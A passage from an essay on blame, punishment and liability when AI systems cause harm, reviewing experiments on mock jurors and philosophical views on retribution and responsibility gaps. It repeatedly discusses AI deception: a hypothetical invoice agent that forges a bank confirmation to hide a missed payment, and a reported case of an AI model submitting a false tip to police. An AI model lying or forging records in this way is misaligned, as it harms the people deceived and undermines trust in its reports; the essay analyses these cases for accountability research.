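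### Whether blaming the machine protects the people behind it

Critics worry that blaming AI lets companies escape blame. Carro and Lagnado's next study is relevant because it added the AI's developer to the story. In one version, Brown asks only for money and goes grocery shopping while the AI works, and the developer has skipped safety tests that could have revealed the problem. Participants rated blame at 82.2 for the developer, 68.5 for the AI and 36.4 for Brown. In the other version, Brown orders the hacking, and the developer has released the AI to beat competitors despite learning in testing that it could help attack banks. The blame ratings were then 87.5 for Brown, 77.8 for the developer and 49.2 for the AI.

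The ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total, and the averages in the first version add up to 187. Participants could therefore blame both the AI and the developer heavily, and they blamed the developer more. Having a developer in the story didn't significantly change how much they blamed the AI, but it lowered Brown's average from 49.7 to 36.4, even though he now left the AI unsupervised.

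Describing an AI system as several components can also reduce the blame its user receives. Carro and Lagnado told another group that the AI consisted of a language model, which planned the hacking, and a separate tool that carried it out. Brown made the same harmless request, but his average blame was only 28.2, compared with 49.7 when the AI was a single system. Unlike the two-part story, the single-system story also mentioned Brown's campaign, but he had received 45 in the first study, which left the campaign out. A firm that describes its software as several interacting components might therefore attract less blame for using it, whatever the firm had done.

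Carro and Lagnado also cite a 2024 study in which Minjoo Joo found that seeing more of a mind in an AI system leads people to blame it more and hold the human involved less accountable. So the worry about shielding seems reasonable for people who use AI systems, but it has less support here when the developer has obviously been careless.

Carro and Lagnado think their results count against a responsibility gap, because people still held humans responsible when an AI acted on its own. But Danaher predicted that people would blame humans in such cases, and that they would often be wrong to do so. The developer was also careless in both versions, so participants had good reason to blame it. A better test of Danaher's prediction would use a careful developer, like the one in the supplier case. If participants still gave that developer a rating near 80, they would probably be scapegoating it.

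The stories describe the AI stealing money but not lying to anyone. A lie could make people blame it more. When participants in the first study explained their ratings, they mentioned intent or foreseeability more often than rule-breaking or autonomy, and a forged bank confirmation is unusually good evidence of intent. But a lie that costs a supplier $40,000 may seem minor next to a bank robbery that costs millions. Researchers could separate these effects by giving participants two versions of the same loss, one in which the agent repeats a false record and one in which it forges the record.

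### People who want to punish machines but doubt it would work

Someone can blame a machine without wanting it punished. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, asked about punishment directly. They recruited 3,315 Americans and gave each a story about an offence in medicine or war. The offender was an AI program, a robot or a human, acting either completely autonomously or under human supervision.

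On a scale from 0 to 3, participants' desire to punish averaged 1.42 for AI programs and robots, compared with 2.41 for humans. They rated the machines' awareness of what they were doing at only 0.54. This is strange if punishment depends on culpability, because participants wanted moderate punishment for something they thought was barely aware of its actions.

Before reading the story, the participants who would judge a machine had also rated what punishing one would achieve, on a five-point scale centered on zero. They tended to disagree that punishment would deter the machine (−0.75) or achieve retribution (−0.89), but tended to agree that the machine could learn from its wrongs (0.55). They also opposed letting machines own assets or have physical independence. Lima and colleagues consider assets a precondition for civil liability, and physical independence a precondition for criminal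 liability.

Lima and colleagues suggest that reform may be the main thing people want from punishing a machine, but their own data don't fit this well. Participants who thought machines could learn from their wrongs didn't want to punish them any more than other participants did (correlation −0.02). Those who thought punishment would deter a machine did want more of it (0.34), and so did those who thought it would achieve retribution (0.28). The apparent contradiction between wanting to punish machines and doubting that it works may therefore come partly from averaging participants who saw no point in punishment and assigned none with others who saw a point and assigned a lot. But correlations of this size leave much of the variation unexplained, and Lima and colleagues report that most participants wanted to punish the machine even though they thought it wouldn't work.

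It also isn't clear what participants had in mind when they chose a level of punishment. Someone who imagined engineers correcting a faulty program might have called the correction punishment for lack of a better word. Lima and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how people imagine a machine being reformed.

They take their results to agree with Danaher's retribution gap, and to extend it, because people also doubt that punishing machines would deter them. People are poor guides to their own motives for punishing, so denying that punishment achieves retribution doesn't rule out wanting it. Like the students in the experiments by Carlsmith and colleagues, the participants might have had a retributive wish that they wouldn't endorse on reflection.

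Lima and colleagues also asked about others who could be liable, such as the manufacturer, and participants wanted to punish all of them to a similar degree. When the machine was completely autonomous, participants wanted more punishment for the machine and everyone connected with it, except its supervisor. So the machine's greater autonomy didn't reduce the punishment people wanted for its manufacturer here either.

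When a machine treats people badly, their actions may differ from what they say in a survey. Richard Ferdig and Punya Mishra tested this in 2004 with a game in which a computer program divided money between itself and a player. As Ungless and colleagues describe it, players who discovered the program's "deceit" gave up some of their own money if the program would also get less. They later recognized that money means nothing to a computer. A supplier who paid $500 to have an AI agent deleted after the firm had already fixed it would be doing something similar.

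This experiment is the closest of these to AI deception, but the "deceit" was an unfair split, not a false statement. The players also may not have thought that the program deserved to lose anything, since some people refuse a bad deal whether a person or a machine offers it. Still, the players gave up real money, which survey participants don't have to do.

### The satisfaction gap

Ungless and colleagues use this conflict between considered judgments and impulses to argue that nobody knows what would satisfy people harmed by AI. They worry about a "satisfaction gap" between what the law does and what the public expects. This gap could open because a court punishes nobody, punishes someone the public considers the wrong party, or punishes the right party in a way that doesn't seem like punishment.

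This gap and Danaher's retribution gap can each exist without the other. Suppose a court finds that an executive knowingly released an AI agent that forged documents, and sends the executive to prison. There is no retribution gap, because someone deserved punishment and got it. But the victims might still be unsatisfied if they wanted the agent destroyed. Now suppose that everyone involved was careful, and that a court satisfies the victims by having the agent deleted. Nobody deserved punishment, so Danaher's gap remains, though people may not notice it.

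The size of the satisfaction gap is unknown, and some existing measurements may hide it. Ungless and colleagues describe an experiment by the psychologist Adam Waytz and others on an accident involving an automated car. Participants said how far the engineer should be "punished", the company "punished financially" and the car "destroyed". The questions assume that destroying the car is equivalent to punishing the engineer. But participants who wanted the car destroyed might only have wanted to keep it off the road. Ungless and colleagues think researchers should ask people directly whether they consider deletion or the loss of virtual assets a punishment.

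The philosopher Trystan Goetze writes that blame without a responsible subject is "merely shouting into the void". Ungless and colleagues, drawing on Mulligan's argument about satisfaction, reply that such blame may still help victims. Their reply is most persuasive for measures that harm no one, such as a public statement condemning what the machine did.

People may also want less punishment once someone repairs the damage. Ungless and colleagues mention evidence that an effective repair can calm people who are angry at a machine, while failing to attempt one can lead to abuse. If so, what victims want on the day they discover the deception poorly predicts what will satisfy them a year later, and surveys that measure only the first reaction will exaggerate the gap.

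### Where mock jurors move the blame

When people blame an AI system, courts can't satisfy them by holding it liable, because current law doesn't treat it as a legal person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to this blame by asking 199 Americans to act as jurors in civil cases and assign each party a percentage of the fault. In many states, these percentages determine how much a victim receives.

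Each participant judged two of four stories, all of which ended in a $100,000 loss:

- A fan uses AI and other software to make recordings of an influencer crying for help, and shares them online. A scammer plays one to her husband, who pays a ransom without calling her.
- A man follows an AI diet plan that a friend gave him, along with the friend's own advice to fast. He ignores a warning to see a doctor first, and the fasting damages his kidneys.
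- An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces long excerpts for strangers. The publisher cancels the book deal.
- A restaurant owner asks an AI system to speed up a website on a server shared with a neighbor's shop. The AI deletes the shop's records without asking anyone.

In these stories, only the scammer intends the loss, and the scammer isn't being judged. The AI makes mistakes but doesn't lie. The study is therefore about harm done without ill will, and one would expect people to blame an AI system less for that than for a forgery.

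The participants first learned a three-part legal test of fault: the party acted without reasonable care, the harm depended on what the party did, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. They then divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and its deployer (the company that built and ran it). Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some of the fault at least once. Participants assigned it fault much more often when it had leaked the novel or deleted the records than when it had only supplied a recording or a diet plan.

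Some of these participants seem to have treated the AI as a separate wrongdoer. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting the shop's records without checking, and thought the deployer deserved no separate blame because the deployer wasn't directly involved. Critics worry that blaming the AI will shield deployers in this way. Another also blamed the AI but pointed out that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it to.

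Belief in machine minds doesn't seem to explain much of this. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants how far the AI systems they used every day could plan, control themselves and feel pleasure or pain. People who gave higher answers blamed the AI in the stories only slightly more, and the difference could have been due to chance. Two-thirds said the systems they used could not feel pleasure or pain at all. Joo's finding suggests that such beliefs matter more, but the mock jurors rated familiar systems rather than the ones on trial, which may have weakened the link between their ratings and blame.

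Nguyen and colleagues then told the participants that the AI system wasn't a legal person and couldn't bear any fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the three remaining parties. Three participants who judged the leaked novel had started with exactly the same percentages, but they ended up with very different ones:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
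| Juror A, second time | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, second time | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, second time | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A gave the AI's 15% of the fault to the deployer. Juror B spread it among everyone else in proportion to the fault they already had. Juror C reduced the deployer's share and gave the victim and the user much larger ones.

Whether B moved blame onto the wrong people depends on where the AI's share should have gone. Nguyen and colleagues call blame that ends up with the victim or the user "blame leakage", and they measure it in two ways. The absolute measure assumes that the deployer should take all of the AI's fault, so it adds up any increases for the victim and the user and subtracts any decreases. If *a* is the AI's original share and *d* is the change in the deployer's share, then

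leakage = *a* − *d*.

Juror A's leakage is 15 − 15 = 0, and B's is 15 − 7 = 8. Juror C's is 15 − (−10) = 25, which is more than the AI's original share because C also reduced the deployer's own fault.

The proportional measure assumes that the remaining parties should keep their relative shares. It multiplies each original share by 100/(100 − *a*), which here gives the victim 11.8%, the deployer 47.1% and the user 41.2%. Only fault above these levels counts as leakage. Juror B's verdict now has no leakage apart from rounding, while juror C's still gives the victim and the user 17 points too many between them.

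Participants had given the AI some fault in 97 of the 389 verdicts that passed the checks. By the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of these 97 (73%), to the victim alone in 23, to the user alone in 31 and to both in 17. The proportional measure leaves out two verdicts in which participants had given the AI all of the fault. By that measure, blame leaked in only 26 of the remaining 95 (27%), to the victim alone in 10, to the user alone in 13 and to both in 3.

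The 73% figure depends heavily on the assumption that deployers should answer for everything their AI systems do. Nguyen and colleagues don't fully commit to this assumption, but they support it by comparing the AI to an employee, since employers are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit at work. The assumption is least plausible for the ransom and diet plan stories, where the deployer did nothing to cause the loss. About a quarter of the 97 verdicts came from these two stories, and jurors who didn't assign the AI's share to the deployer in them may have been right.

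The 27% figure is therefore better evidence that people move blame to someone who doesn't deserve it, though it isn't conclusive, because some participants may have changed their minds about the case. Nguyen and colleagues can't say how often this happened, since they had no comparison group that divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list. The 26 verdicts are also only about 7% of those that passed the checks. Most participants either hadn't blamed the AI or didn't burden the victim and the user disproportionately when they could no longer blame it. One of them reasoned, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

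Leakage can be expensive for victims. Suppose each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault, and the user has no money. The author of the leaked novel would receive $55,000 from the deployer under juror A's verdict, $47,000 under B's and $30,000 under C's, although all three jurors began with the same opinion of everyone involved.

The last part of the experiment is relevant to Danaher's fear that people will stretch concepts such as negligence to reach someone they can punish. Some participants learned about legal rules with thresholds, where a small change in fault has a large effect on who pays. For example, under joint and several liability, a deployer with just 1% of the fault might have to pay everything the defendants owe. Participants could have used such rules to make a company pay by assigning it slightly more fault than they believed it had, but few did. Their verdict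 crossed one of these thresholds in 10 of 258 cases, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who hadn't learned about such a rule. Across all the rules, the share of verdicts on the side of the threshold that favored the victim rose by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

The few participants who crossed a threshold didn't give money as the reason. One raised the deployer's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, the level at which it might have to pay everyone's share, and justified this by assuming that the deployer had led the user to think the data was safe, which wasn't in the story. This resembles Alicke's finding that disliking someone affects what people think that person caused. But it was rare among these participants, who had just learned a careful definition of fault and had no angry victim in front of them. Jurors in a real trial might be more prone to it.

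A lie might also make blame more likely to leak to the victim. In the ransom story, participants could blame the husband for paying without calling his wife. In the supplier case, jurors could say that the supplier should have checked with the bank before ordering materials. A deceived person has nearly always failed to check something, so people can usually find a reason to blame them.

### Attacks on self-driving cars and the moral crumple zone

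Real cases can show where people direct their anger, but to show scapegoating, one also has to know what the target deserved. In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. That year, people in nearby Chandler attacked vans belonging to Waymo, a different self-driving car company, by throwing rocks at them and slashing their tyres. One man pointed a revolver at a van and told police that he hated the cars and that Uber had killed someone.

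Waymo had no part in Herzberg's death, so anyone who attacked its vans to avenge her was punishing the wrong company and endangering the people inside who supervised the vans. That would be scapegoating, or something close to it. But residents also objected to companies testing cars on their streets, and someone who slashes a tyre for that reason is protesting against something Waymo did. The attacks are good evidence that people will take out their anger on machines, but weaker evidence that they do so because they can't find anyone who deserves it, especially since Uber was an obvious candidate.

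Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the car's safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human operator is given too much responsibility for what an automated system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Nguyen and colleagues connect their idea of blame leakage to hers, and the leakage to users in their experiment is a small-scale version of the moral crumple zone.

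The safety driver fits this description only in part. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone instead of the road, so she deserved some blame. But they also criticized Uber for poor safety planning and inadequate supervision of its drivers. If she was a scapegoat, it was because she alone received a criminal penalty for a failure that others had contributed to. Her case doesn't need a retribution gap to explain it, since both she and people at the company were at fault.

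### A chatbot's false promise and a false police tip

A company can also try to move blame in the other direction, from itself to the machine. An Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When he asked a Canadian tribunal to order a refund, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument in 2024. According to Ungless and colleagues, the ruling made the airline as responsible for its chatbot's accuracy as for its website's content.

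Ungless and colleagues see the airline's defence as an attempt at "agency laundering", using an algorithm to distance oneself from an outcome one is responsible for. The attempt failed, but it confirms Danaher's suspicion that companies have a motive to blame their machines. The case shows very little about what the public wants, because the customer wanted his money back and only the airline could give it to him. Nor is there any sign that the chatbot deceived him in the sense that the supplier's agent did, since nobody has shown that it had information contradicting its wrong answer.

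A more recent case is closer to deception. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, where it was marked as spam. *Fortune* and *The Business Times* reported in October that the police had called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". The police were criticizing Anthropic's conduct rather than the model's character.

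This isn't scapegoating, because a company can be expected to monitor its own tests and to tell the police promptly when one of its models has misled them. The evidence is a single official statement, and an angry public might have reacted differently. But it suggests that people don't always need to blame the machine for something that looks like lying, as long as they can find a related human failure.

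The failure was also roughly in proportion to the harm, since the tip doesn't seem to have led to anything. If the police had arrested an innocent person because of it, that person's family would probably have wanted someone to answer for the false accusation itself, not just for Anthropic's slow reporting. If Anthropic had noticed the tip within an hour and called the police immediately, the family might have had nobody to blame for the accusation except Claude.

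## What to do when no one deserves the punishment people want

In the supplier case, an investigation might clear both the firm and the developer, but the supplier might still want someone to suffer for the forged bank confirmation. Some philosophers think people should resist this wish, and others think people should welcome some retribution gaps. Someone blameless could also take responsibility, or the victim could receive help that doesn't depend on finding a culprit.

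### Resisting the wish to punish

Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, argues that people shouldn't act on their wish for retribution when a robot causes harm and nobody deserves blame:

1. The wish comes from intuitions that punishment is worthwhile apart from any good it does.
2. Anger produces these intuitions, and it evolved to do so because of their effects.
3. Intuitions that people have because of their effects are no evidence that punishment has value apart from its effects.
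4. The intuitions therefore can't justify retribution when a robot causes harm.
5. Acting on them when there is no proper target is likely to lead to scapegoating.
6. People therefore shouldn't act on them in such cases.

The second and third steps come from *The Evolution of Retribution* (Wiegman, 2017), which describes an experiment by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter to show how anger might have evolved. Players in groups of four each received 20 units of money and could invest any amount of it in a shared project. Each unit invested paid 0.4 units to each of the four players. If everyone invested everything, each player finished with 32 units. But if one player invested nothing while the others invested everything, that player finished with 44 and the others with 24 each. By the sixth round, 59% of players were investing nothing.

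In another version, players could pay one unit to take three from someone else. By the sixth round, 39% were investing everything and 78% were investing at least 15 units. Players never met the same person twice, so they had nothing to gain by punishing anyone, yet more than 80% did so at least once. They punished just as often in the last round, when there was no later round in which others could benefit. They also said they would feel angrier at players who had invested much less than the rest of their group. Anger seems to make people respond to what someone did rather than to what punishment will achieve, and so to help groups cooperate better. Wiegman treats the experiment mainly as an illustration of how this history of anger could have happened, and only as slight evidence that it did.

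Wiegman also imagines Pinocchio as a cyborg whose maker, Geppetto, expects bullies to pick on him. Geppetto gives him a strong urge to fight back so that bullies will learn to leave him alone. Pinocchio comes to believe that standing up to bullies is worth doing whatever the result. If he found out why he had the urge, he should stop treating it as evidence for that belief. He might still be wise to follow it, since doing so could keep the bullies away. Similarly, Wiegman's argument doesn't rule out punishing people for the good that punishment does. Wiegman first applies the argument to the claim that punishment is good in itself, and in a later chapter to the claim that it is right in itself.

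This argument may apply too broadly, because if anger is no evidence that a careful developer should suffer, it is no evidence that the con artist should either. Kraaijeveld accepts this and says the point applies wherever people use such intuitions to justify punishment. The pensioners who lost their deposits would probably disagree, since they may be more certain that the con artist deserves prison than of any theory about how anger evolved.

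But bad evidence for a conclusion doesn't make the conclusion false. The con artist may deserve prison for reasons that don't depend on anyone's anger, and Kraaijeveld allows that retribution might have some other justification. A court could also imprison the con artist to protect other pensioners, whereas imprisoning a developer who had already taken every reasonable precaution would protect few people. So someone who accepts the argument can still treat the two differently, though retributivists will object that protecting the public is the wrong reason to punish a con artist.

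Wiegman answers a broader version of the worry, that people's sense that pain is bad might be equally unreliable because it also evolved to help them survive. Wiegman replies that survival can be part of what makes a life go well, so an intuition that evolved to aid survival may also be a guide to what is good. By contrast, the value punishment is supposed to have apart from its effects can't depend on those effects. This is a good reply, but the argument assumes that belief in desert comes mainly from anger. Someone who reached that belief by thinking about fairness could reasonably say the argument doesn't apply to them.

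The argument is also about punishment, not resentment. The pensioners' resentment could be a fitting response to the con artist's ill will even if making him suffer had no value in itself.

In the supplier case, a retributivist can reach Kraaijeveld's conclusion without appealing to evolution, because retributive justice forbids intentionally punishing the innocent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice*. The debunking argument is more useful earlier, while the supplier is still deciding whether the developer was careful. An angry supplier may feel that someone must deserve to suffer and then look for faults in the developer's tests until it finds one. It would do better to remember that it would probably be just as angry if the tests had no faults.

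Kraaijeveld thinks people can learn to control the wish to punish, and borrows a method that philosophers and psychologists have proposed for unconscious racial bias. People rehearse an if-then plan until it becomes automatic. Here the plan would be, "If I learn that a robot has caused harm but can't identify anyone to blame, I will think that retribution is not the right response." Kraaijeveld doesn't report any test of the method for this purpose.

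The plan could also lead a victim to give up on retribution when someone does deserve blame. When an AI system has lied and its developer controls the records, the victim may be unable to identify anyone to blame because somebody is hiding the evidence. Kraaijeveld partly deals with this by suggesting that victims first plan to look for someone to blame when a robot causes harm. The supplier should add to its plan that it will give up on retribution only after someone independent has examined the developer's tests and the firm's instructions to the agent.

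### Accepting some responsibility gaps

Danaher first presented the retribution gap mainly as a danger, though he also saw it as an opportunity for critics of retribution. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he argues that people should sometimes welcome responsibility gaps because they can relieve people of tragic choices. In a tragic choice, someone has two obligations, can't meet both, and can't show that either outweighs the other. For example, a doctor with two dying patients may have time to save only one, so she will fail someone she has a duty to help whatever she does.

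Danaher follows the philosopher Bernard Williams in comparing such conflicts to conflicts between desires. A man who thinks he got married on a Friday will drop that belief when he learns that the date was a Saturday. But if he wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York and chooses Aruba, he may still wish he had seen New York. Similarly, the doctor may feel for years that she owed something to the patient who died.

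People cope with tragic choices by pretending they aren't tragic, by making them and living with the guilt, or by handing them to someone else. Pretending requires self-deception, and those who make the choice themselves often face unfair blame as well as guilt. Handing the choice to someone else can move the burden to them, as when social media companies pay moderators to look at traumatic material so that users don't have to. Danaher thinks a machine can take on the burden without suffering from it, at least with current technology. But this relieves people only if they don't hold someone responsible for the machine's choice. He limits the argument to tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to trust.

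The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci disagrees. In a case Danaher adapts from him, hospital managers let a machine decide how to divide money among treatments. Di Nucci would say they are as responsible for the result as if they had divided the money themselves. Danaher replies that two farmers who can't agree on how to share a field may be right to ask an arbitrator, and they aren't responsible for where the arbitrator draws the line. He adds that the managers wouldn't deserve blame for a tragic choice even if they made it themselves, so they don't escape any deserved blame by delegating it.

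This argument is persuasive about blame, but the farmers can ask the arbitrator to explain her decision and can complain if she took a bribe. The hospital's patients may have nobody to ask unless the managers remain answerable for the machine.

Danaher's argument doesn't cover the supplier's agent, because the agent didn't face a tragic choice when it forged the confirmation. It had missed a payment and could have said so. Suppose instead that the firm could pay only one of two suppliers, and the other would go bankrupt. The manager might reasonably let the agent choose, and Danaher's argument could then count against blaming the manager for the choice. But if the agent told the unpaid supplier that the money was on its way, the lie would be a separate wrong. It wouldn't help the other supplier, and it might keep the unpaid one from looking for a loan in time.

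Some lies involve tragic choices. A man dying after a crash might ask the hospital's AI system whether his daughter survived it, when she didn't. Honesty and mercy conflict here, and the nurses might be relieved not to have to answer. The argument could extend to this case if the hospital had discussed such questions beforehand and deliberately left them to the system. Danaher wants people to ask openly, before delegating a choice, whether it is really tragic and whether delegating it is worth the loss of human control. The firm in the supplier case never considered whether its agent should lie to creditors, so it can't claim to have delegated that decision.

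Danaher also thinks it is sometimes better if nobody can see how a system weighs competing values, because visible trade-offs return the burden to the people who designed or approved them. This is risky advice for systems that may deceive. An agent that could pay only one supplier might always pay the one that threatened to sue, and tell the others that it had carefully considered their needs. If nobody could see how it made its decisions, the unpaid suppliers couldn't tell whether this was true.

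Companies could also call ordinary decisions tragic to avoid answering for them. Danaher accepts that this could happen. He proposes scrutinizing a decision before a company delegates it, and using social insurance funds to compensate people if the decision causes serious unexpected harm. The scrutiny would have to come from outside the company, since the company benefits from calling the decision tragic.

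Danaher cites a European Commission report on driverless vehicles that distinguishes a gap in blame from gaps in public explanation and compensation. Using this distinction, the supplier can accept that nobody deserves blame for the forgery and still insist on an explanation and its $40,000.

### Taking responsibility without being at fault

In an example from Williams's essay *Moral Luck*, a lorry driver who is sober, alert and within the speed limit kills a child who runs into the road. Nobody should blame him, but most people would expect him to feel worse than a passenger who saw the accident. They would find it disturbing if he drove on untroubled because it wasn't his fault. Williams called this feeling agent-regret. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, describes it as distress at the bad consequences of acts for which someone is causally but not morally responsible.

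The driver may also want to do something for the child's parents. They might find it important that he attends the funeral or tells them exactly what happened, even though he has done nothing that requires forgiveness. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* argues that people should find ways to respond to those who cause harm through no fault of their own without blaming them, and looks to restorative justice and the law of accidents for guidance.

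In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) applies a similar idea to people who build AI systems. When a child angrily pours hot gravy onto a cousin's lap, everyone expects the child's parents to apologize, check that the cousin isn't hurt and help clean up. If the parents only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, they would seem not to understand what being a parent involves. Goetze explains this through "moral entanglement", which arises when it is unclear where one's own agency ends and somebody else's begins. The parents are entangled in this way because they helped shape the child who poured the gravy.

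Developers are entangled with their systems in a similar way. They choose the training data, decide what to reward, and judge when the training has succeeded. Even if they aren't to blame for a particular harm, Goetze thinks they should apologize, explain what happened, offer compensation and correct the system. In the supplier's case, the developer should do more than prove that its tests were adequate. Goetze prefers this to strict liability, because a rule about who pays doesn't settle how to treat that person or whether they owe an apology.

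Goetze's explanation doesn't fully fit the supplier case, where an investigation could establish what the developer and the agent each did. Even then, the developer would seem to owe the supplier a response, so the duty may not come from uncertainty about agency. The lorry driver's duty doesn't seem to depend on such uncertainty either, and may arise just because he was driving.

Goetze also says that entanglement is stronger when the connection matters more to someone's identity. If so, a company that cared deeply about its invoice agent would owe more than one that thought of it as a minor product, and companies could reduce their duties by caring less. Goetze could avoid this by basing the duty on the developer's role, just as parents have to deal with a mess their child makes even if they take little interest in the child.

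In *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, Kiener (2025) defends "strict moral answerability", the view that someone can owe answers for a harm without having been at fault. He also suggests that people can become responsible by choosing to be, much as making a promise creates an obligation. A careful developer who volunteers doesn't become blameworthy, but can become obliged to explain what happened, apologize, check on the supplier and try to prevent another forgery.

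If the developer takes responsibility, the supplier gains some control over what happens after the lie, much as a promise gives some control to the person who receives it. A friend who helps someone move house out of kindness can leave whenever he likes. If he has promised to help, the person moving can insist that he stay or tell him he is free to go. Victims may similarly want to be owed an explanation as well as to receive one. The supplier can then complain if the developer stops answering emails, or decide that it has heard enough. That control may matter more to someone who has been deceived than to someone who has been in an accident.

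Either the developer or the firm could meaningfully claim responsibility for the forgery, because the developer built the agent and the firm gave it the job. A stranger who claimed responsibility would only confuse the supplier.

An obvious problem is that nobody has to volunteer, and if a developer refuses, the supplier is no better off. But volunteering may sometimes be a duty, particularly when the harm is serious and nobody else can step forward. A company could also agree to answer for its agents' conduct as a condition of selling them. Such an agreement is much easier to defend than strict command responsibility, because managers would have to answer questions and repair harm but wouldn't go to prison for something they couldn't prevent.

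Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that the difficulty is too much responsibility rather than too little. The supplier might well agree after a week of trying to get an answer, since the firm could say that the developer built the agent, the developer could say that the firm was using it, and each could truthfully add that it was not at fault. An agreement about which company answers first would help the supplier more than a finding that both are partly responsible.

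A company may also accept responsibility just to make a complaint go away. Suppose the developer writes, "We take full responsibility," offers a $500 credit and asks the supplier to sign a confidentiality agreement. The developer has admitted nothing specific, and the supplier knows no more than before. Now suppose the developer instead signs an enforceable contract to hand over the agent's logs within two weeks, pay the $40,000 and let an outside auditor test the corrected agent. This second offer would meet some of the supplier's needs even if the developer made it mainly to protect its reputation, while the first would only placate the supplier, even if the person who wrote it was sincere.

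Even a generous offer to take responsibility can end an investigation too early. The firm might make one because it wants to keep the supplier's business, and nobody would then find out that the developer had ignored a warning about forged documents. So whoever takes responsibility should agree to disclose evidence against itself and others, and the supplier shouldn't have to give up claims against anyone else in return.

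A supplier that wants the liar to suffer won't get that retribution from a developer that willingly answers its questions. But a victim's anger often includes the thought that nobody cares what happened, and someone who steps forward can show that this isn't true.

### Meeting the victim's other needs

If the forger had been a human clerk who then fled the country, the supplier would still need to know what happened, restore its reputation, stop the next forgery and recover its money. None of these needs depends on catching the clerk, and most don't depend on anyone having been at fault.

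Retributivists can object that this changes the subject. Danaher's example of the banks suggests that payments from a company may not satisfy people who want individuals to suffer, and a victim who has received $40,000 and a full explanation might still be angry. That is true, but the supplier would need most of these remedies even if there were someone to punish. And if nobody deserves punishment, any further satisfaction would require making an innocent person suffer.

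Disclosure should come first because the evidence can disappear. If the developer deletes the agent right away to show how seriously it takes the forgery, it may destroy the only means of finding out why the agent lied. Before deleting anything, the developer should save the logs, the version of the model that was running and the firm's instructions, and give copies to someone who works for neither company. The supplier should also learn whether other creditors received forged confirmations. It may not be entitled to every detail, since the logs could contain other customers' bank records, but an independent investigator could read the logs and report what matters.

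Acknowledgement is more specific than an apology. The firm could write to the supplier's creditors to say that the confirmation was false, that it came from the firm's system and that the supplier had good reason to rely on it. The letter costs very little and doesn't accuse anyone. A lawyer might advise against sending it because a court could treat it as an admission, so lawmakers might need to protect such statements before companies will make them.

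Correction matters most to people the agent hasn't deceived yet. *The risks of autonomous machines* argues that there are no responsibility gaps, because the harm machines cause is either blameless or indirectly the fault of people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. On this view, the real problem is a "control gap", which exists when a machine poses more risk than is morally acceptable. This shifts attention from blame for the last forgery to the likelihood of another. The firm could have the bank send payment confirmations directly to suppliers, so the agent has no opportunity to forge them. This would be more reliable than counting on training to make the agent honest.

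Even if its makers were careful, the forgery is blameless only if the agent isn't a proper target of blame either. A machine with an acceptable level of risk will still occasionally harm someone, and that person will need compensation.

The philosopher Christian List, whom Altehenger and Menges quote, suggests backing an AI system's responsibility with assets, guarantees or insurance, so that the system or its legal representatives could pay when it causes harm. This would help with the objection that companies could pass their liability to a machine with no money. Suppose 100,000 firms use AI agents, and each year one in a thousand causes a $40,000 loss that is nobody's fault. A fund could cover all 100 losses by charging each firm $40 a year, plus a share of the fund's running costs.

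However, firms might find it cheaper to pay that charge than to prevent forgeries. The fund should therefore charge firms more if their agents keep deceiving people, and recover its money from anyone found to have been careless. It would also need to pay victims before settling disputes over who was careless, or they would be no better off than if they had gone to court.

The supplier would be safest if everyone knew in advance who would have to pay. The firm could promise in its contracts to cover losses caused by its agents' false statements, and ask the developer for a similar promise. Large companies can negotiate such terms, but a small supplier probably can't, and a stranger whom an agent deceives has no contract. Abbott and Sarch's "Responsible Person" would solve part of this problem by naming someone with a duty to supervise each system.

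Legislators have begun to address liability. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a 2026 Colorado law that replaced the state's AI Act divides liability between the developers of automated decision systems and the companies that deploy them, in proportion to each one's fault. If a rejected job applicant won $40,000 for illegal discrimination, and a court found the developer 75% at fault and the employer 25%, the developer's share would be $30,000 and the employer's $10,000.

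The Colorado rule wouldn't help the supplier, because it covers only claims under the state's antidiscrimination law that arise from important decisions such systems materially influenced. Even a broader version wouldn't help, because it would only divide fault, and no one in this case is at fault.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest applying joint and several liability to people and companies that use or deploy generative AI without reasonable care, so that a victim could collect everything they owe from any one of them. Suppose the firm and the developer had both been careless, the developer had then gone bankrupt, and a jury put 10% of the fault on the supplier, 30% on the firm and 60% on the developer. The supplier would get $12,000 from the firm if each defendant paid only its own share, but could collect $36,000 from it under the proposed rule. The firm would then pay twice as much for the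 developer's fault as for its own, which seems harsh, but otherwise the supplier would bear that part of the loss. Few of the mock jurors adjusted their verdicts to take advantage of such a rule. The rule wouldn't apply in the original case, though, because the firm and the developer were careful.

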